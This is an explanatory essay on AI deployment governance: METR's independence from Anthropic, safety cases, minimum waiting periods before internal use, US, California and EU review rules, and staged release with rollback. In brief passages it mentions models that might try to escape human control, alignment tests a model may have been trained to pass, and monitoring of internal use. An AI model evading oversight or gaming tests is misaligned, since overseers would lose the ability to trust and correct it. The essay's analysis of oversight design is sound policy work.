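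*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR is also small. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the research speed-up assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, with about fifteen interviews. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access at any time.

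METR took no payment for that work apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and its willingness to contradict the company counts against the charge that it is captured. Evaluators may also get more staff, since Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). But a large commercial partner has more to lose from an unfavorable report than a nonprofit that charges no fee. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can tell the public that a release was a mistake but can't stop one. Only a law could prevent Anthropic from ending the arrangement, and Amodei has proposed such a law, with embedded evaluators as one of its five principles.

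### Challenging a safety case

An embedded evaluator needs specific claims to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer state its safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify each one and report the result publicly. Suppose a safety case includes the claim that monitors cover every internal use of a model. A separate team could list all the jobs running on the company's computers and compare them with the monitoring records. A single unmonitored job would disprove the claim, but almost no finding would disprove a general claim that monitoring is "robust".

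Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk about verification, because developers don't yet make structured claims of this kind. No one has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, either. Good scores on alignment tests may show only that training taught the model to do well on them. Evaluators can already check claims about procedures, such as the one about monitoring, but it is much harder to test claims about what a model would do in a situation it has never faced.

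Other industries have used safety cases for longer, and not always with good results. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, so they treated the document as paperwork. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, has argued that the format encourages this mistake. People who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence to support that conclusion, she says, when they would learn more by trying to disprove it.

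*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a mild example of one-sided presentation in Anthropic's August risk report. The public version stated that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence matched the central estimate, but it gave readers the impression that the speedup was clearly below the threshold, which was set at 2.

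The usual response is to have a second team write the case against release. Haddon-Cave suggested renaming safety cases "risk cases" to change what their writers look for. But a team may not achieve much if it argues against release only because that is its assignment. In experiments by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, people came up with more original ideas when they faced someone who really disagreed than when they faced a devil's advocate. A company could choose challengers who already have doubts about the model, or pay them for each false claim they find. Publishing both cases would also let outsiders judge whether the challengers had really tried.

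### Waiting before a model goes to work

If reviewers check only public releases, a developer can use a model internally for months before it is reviewed. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that even a model nobody uses can be dangerous if someone steals it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 2026) proposes a minimum wait before internal use. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. For a fixed number of days afterward, staff could use that version only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

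Changing any of the weights changes the fingerprint, so a developer couldn't test one version and quietly deploy another. The rule would cover a family of models once any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its waiting period. Training could continue during the waiting period. In annawang's view, blocking training would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage.

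Anthropic announced a narrower trial on November 30, along with its other delays. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it for research that improves the capabilities of later models. Employees can still use the model for other work. According to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026), Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and he has said the period may grow.

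A longer wait gives testers a better chance of finding a fault, but how much better depends on how often the fault appears. If testing reveals a fault once every 20 days on average, testers have a 50% chance of finding it within 14 days and a 95% chance within 60 days. For a fault that appears once every 200 days, the chances are 7% and 26%. Testers can make up for a short wait by running many copies of the model at once, unless the fault takes weeks of continuous work to develop. That exception could become important, because annawang expects more capable models to have more problems involving long tasks, memory and large groups of agents.

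A waiting period is useful only if people use or test the system during it. In July 2026, GitHub introduced a delay for Dependabot, its tool that suggests updates to the outside code a program relies on. Dependabot now waits three days after a new version appears before suggesting it, except for security fixes, which go through at once. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) explains that the delay gives other people time to notice a compromised version. When only testers can use an AI model, there are no other early users to notice problems, so the wait reveals nothing if the testers are busy elsewhere.

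Each wait also delays development by less than its own length, because the company can keep using its previous model for research. Suppose the newest model lets a company do research at 2.2 times its normal speed, and the previous model at 2.0 times. Over 14 days with the older model, the company does 28 days' worth of normal research instead of 30.8. It could make up the difference in slightly more than a day with the new one. Gould and Bostock (2026) made a similar point in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using a published model of AI progress. In that model, waiting 14 days before using each new system for research delays artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days in total, far less than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped to gain by pacing development.

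Their figures depend on an uncertain model of the future, but the reason for the small delay is simple and probably right. A waiting period would therefore do little to slow progress, but it would be a useful time for testing, since the company would get two more weeks of tests and lose only about a day of progress.

### Waits, deadlines and backlogs

The drug-approval studies suggested, but didn't prove, that reviewers who hurry to meet a deadline approve more unsafe drugs. A minimum wait instead sets the earliest date a review may end, so a reviewer who can't approve a model before day 14 has no reason to skip a test on day 5. But if the research team plans to start using the model on day 15, the minimum wait becomes a deadline too. Suppose thorough testing takes 10 days for half of all models and 20 days for the rest. Reviewers would face pressure to cut the 20-day tests short. The wait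 should therefore last until the minimum period is over and the tests are complete, and nobody should schedule work for day 15 on the assumption that the model will pass.

Two Netflix engineers raise another objection, which applies to any freeze on deployment. *The Freeze Paradox* (QCon San Francisco, 2026), a summary of their talk, describes an illusion of safety that ends when the freeze lifts and a backlog of changes goes live at once. A freeze also delays security patches. An AI developer can reduce the first problem by giving each version its own waiting period, so that the periods don't all end on the same day, and the second by keeping the exception for emergencies. That exception needs a strict definition, because a company in a race can easily describe its situation as an emergency.

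Delaying only the public release could make matters worse, because the company could keep building on a model that outsiders can't examine. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against such a delay unless the developer also delays development and internal use. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would let developers use only publicly released models for their own AI research. This would close the gap between internal use and public release without a fixed wait, but it would also give developers a strong new reason to rush releases, because their research would depend on them.

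### What governments see before a release

A developer bears only part of the harm that a bad release causes, so even a perfectly consistent one may accept too much risk. Governments can review releases on behalf of everyone else. They currently do so in rather different ways:

| Rules | What happens before release | Whether officials can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| US federal framework | The government may get access to a top model up to 30 days in advance | Not under the framework, which is voluntary, but officials have used other powers |
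| California's SB 53 | A large developer publishes its safety framework and, by the day of release, a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks | No |
| EU code of practice | The developer evaluates the model, decides whether the risk is acceptable, and gives regulators a report by the day of release | Not under the code, but the AI Act lets the European Commission restrict or withdraw a model |

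The American framework comes from an executive order of June 2026 that expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. The Lawfare article on the withdrawal of Anthropic's two models that month nevertheless calls the result a licensing system in practice. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI did so. A company that saw this may not regard the next request as voluntary.

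Lawfare's description fits how the system works, but a real licensing system would normally have published criteria and a way to appeal. In November 2026, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials wouldn't disclose how the framework operates. A developer therefore can't estimate its chance of passing, and its planners are likely to leave that chance out of their plans. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell a safety decision from a political favour. Officials have a reason to hide details of the tests, since a developer could train a model to pass the tests, but they could publish the standard without the questions. The 30-day limit may also cause trouble if officials treat it as a deadline.

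California's law relies on disclosure. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and must regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices while giving the state ways to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. One objection is that a company can disclose a serious risk and release the model anyway. Supporters reply that nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules and that the reports will supply the missing evidence, which is a reasonable argument when the harms are small enough to learn from.

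The European code, as quoted in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Few outside evaluators have had that long. METR received access to GPT-5 exactly 20 business days before its release in August 2025 and spent about three weeks testing it. The 20 days of access were apparently the longest documented period among recent models at the time. Anthropic's 14-day wait is only 10 business days.

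All three arrangements leave the first decision to the developer. Belfield's "release gate regulation" would give it to a regulator, and a company that refused to take part could lose access to the most advanced chips. Johnson reports that Amodei has suggested a federal centre for AI standards could decide when a pause is warranted. Either proposal would make the public gate harder to ignore, but would also make one agency's mistakes more consequential.

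### Releases that can be undone

A developer can make a wrong decision less harmful by releasing a model to a few people, monitoring it, and restoring the old version (a rollback) if something goes wrong. A rollback limits the harm from a committee's bias but does not correct the bias itself.

Suppose a model does serious harm in one conversation in a million, and the company recognises the pattern after three cases and then needs a day to restore the old version. With 10 million conversations a day, the first three cases take about seven hours, and another 10 people are harmed during the rollback, making 13 in all. With 100,000 conversations a day, the first three cases take a month, but almost nobody else is harmed during the rollback. The limited release therefore spares the 10 people who would have been harmed during the rollback, but it adds a month's delay, and the company still needs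 three cases to notice the problem.

Reversible release helps only when harm arrives slowly and someone can see it. If an attacker needs the model for only an hour to find a flaw in a hospital's computers, a rollback that takes a day comes too late. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) recommends a quick response to harms that are frequent and spread fast, and longer monitoring for those that build up gradually. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it calls for tests and thresholds before release, with rollback and shutdown still available afterward. Of the 24 countries it assessed, fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling deployments or for sharing reports of incidents and near misses.

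Developers can also roll back training. In a procedure described by Anthropic, researchers who see signs of misalignment look for the cause, rewind the final stage of training as far as necessary, and try again. They keep monitoring the model after release in case they missed something. Repeated attempts carry the same risk as retrying a failed test. A waiting period before a model helps train its successor offers protection that a later rollback can't, because switching the model off doesn't remove what it contributed.

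### Whether a promised rollback makes the gate laxer

The ability to roll back a release should make the gate somewhat laxer, if the rollback works. Suppose a release has a 95% chance of going well, which gains 4, and a 5% chance of doing serious harm, which loses 100. The expected value is 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 100 = −1.2, so the company should hold the model back. A rollback that always halved the harm would raise the expected value to 1.3, and releasing would make sense. For the release to at least break even, the rollback has to halve the harm at least 48% of the time.

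The committee could overlook the condition attached to a rollback, just as it could with a sure option behind a gate. Suppose the engineers report that a rollback succeeds 90% of the time if the team notices the problem, and that the team notices half of all problems. The rollback then helps in only 45% of cases, which is too low to justify the release. A committee that remembers only the 90% will approve it. Nobody has tested whether people reason this way about rollback, but the engineers' 90% figure is conditional in the same way as "if the model passes, the payoff is certain".

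Evidence from other fields is mixed. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers with safer cars take more risks, enough to cancel much of the benefit. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav later found that American seat-belt laws reduced deaths, with no significant sign of more dangerous driving. In software, where teams can often undo a change within minutes, *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) cites data on 22,000 developers showing a 31% rise in changes that went through without any review. AI tools were writing much more of the code over the same period, so easy rollback may have had little to do with the rise. Some software changes, such as deleting data, also cannot be undone.

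A company can guard against a lax safety review by making the committee record how likely the team is to notice each kind of harm and how likely a rollback is to work in time. Rehearsing the rollback before release would at least test the rollback estimate. For harms that nobody could reverse, such as a leak of dangerous instructions, the committee should set its threshold as though no rollback existed.
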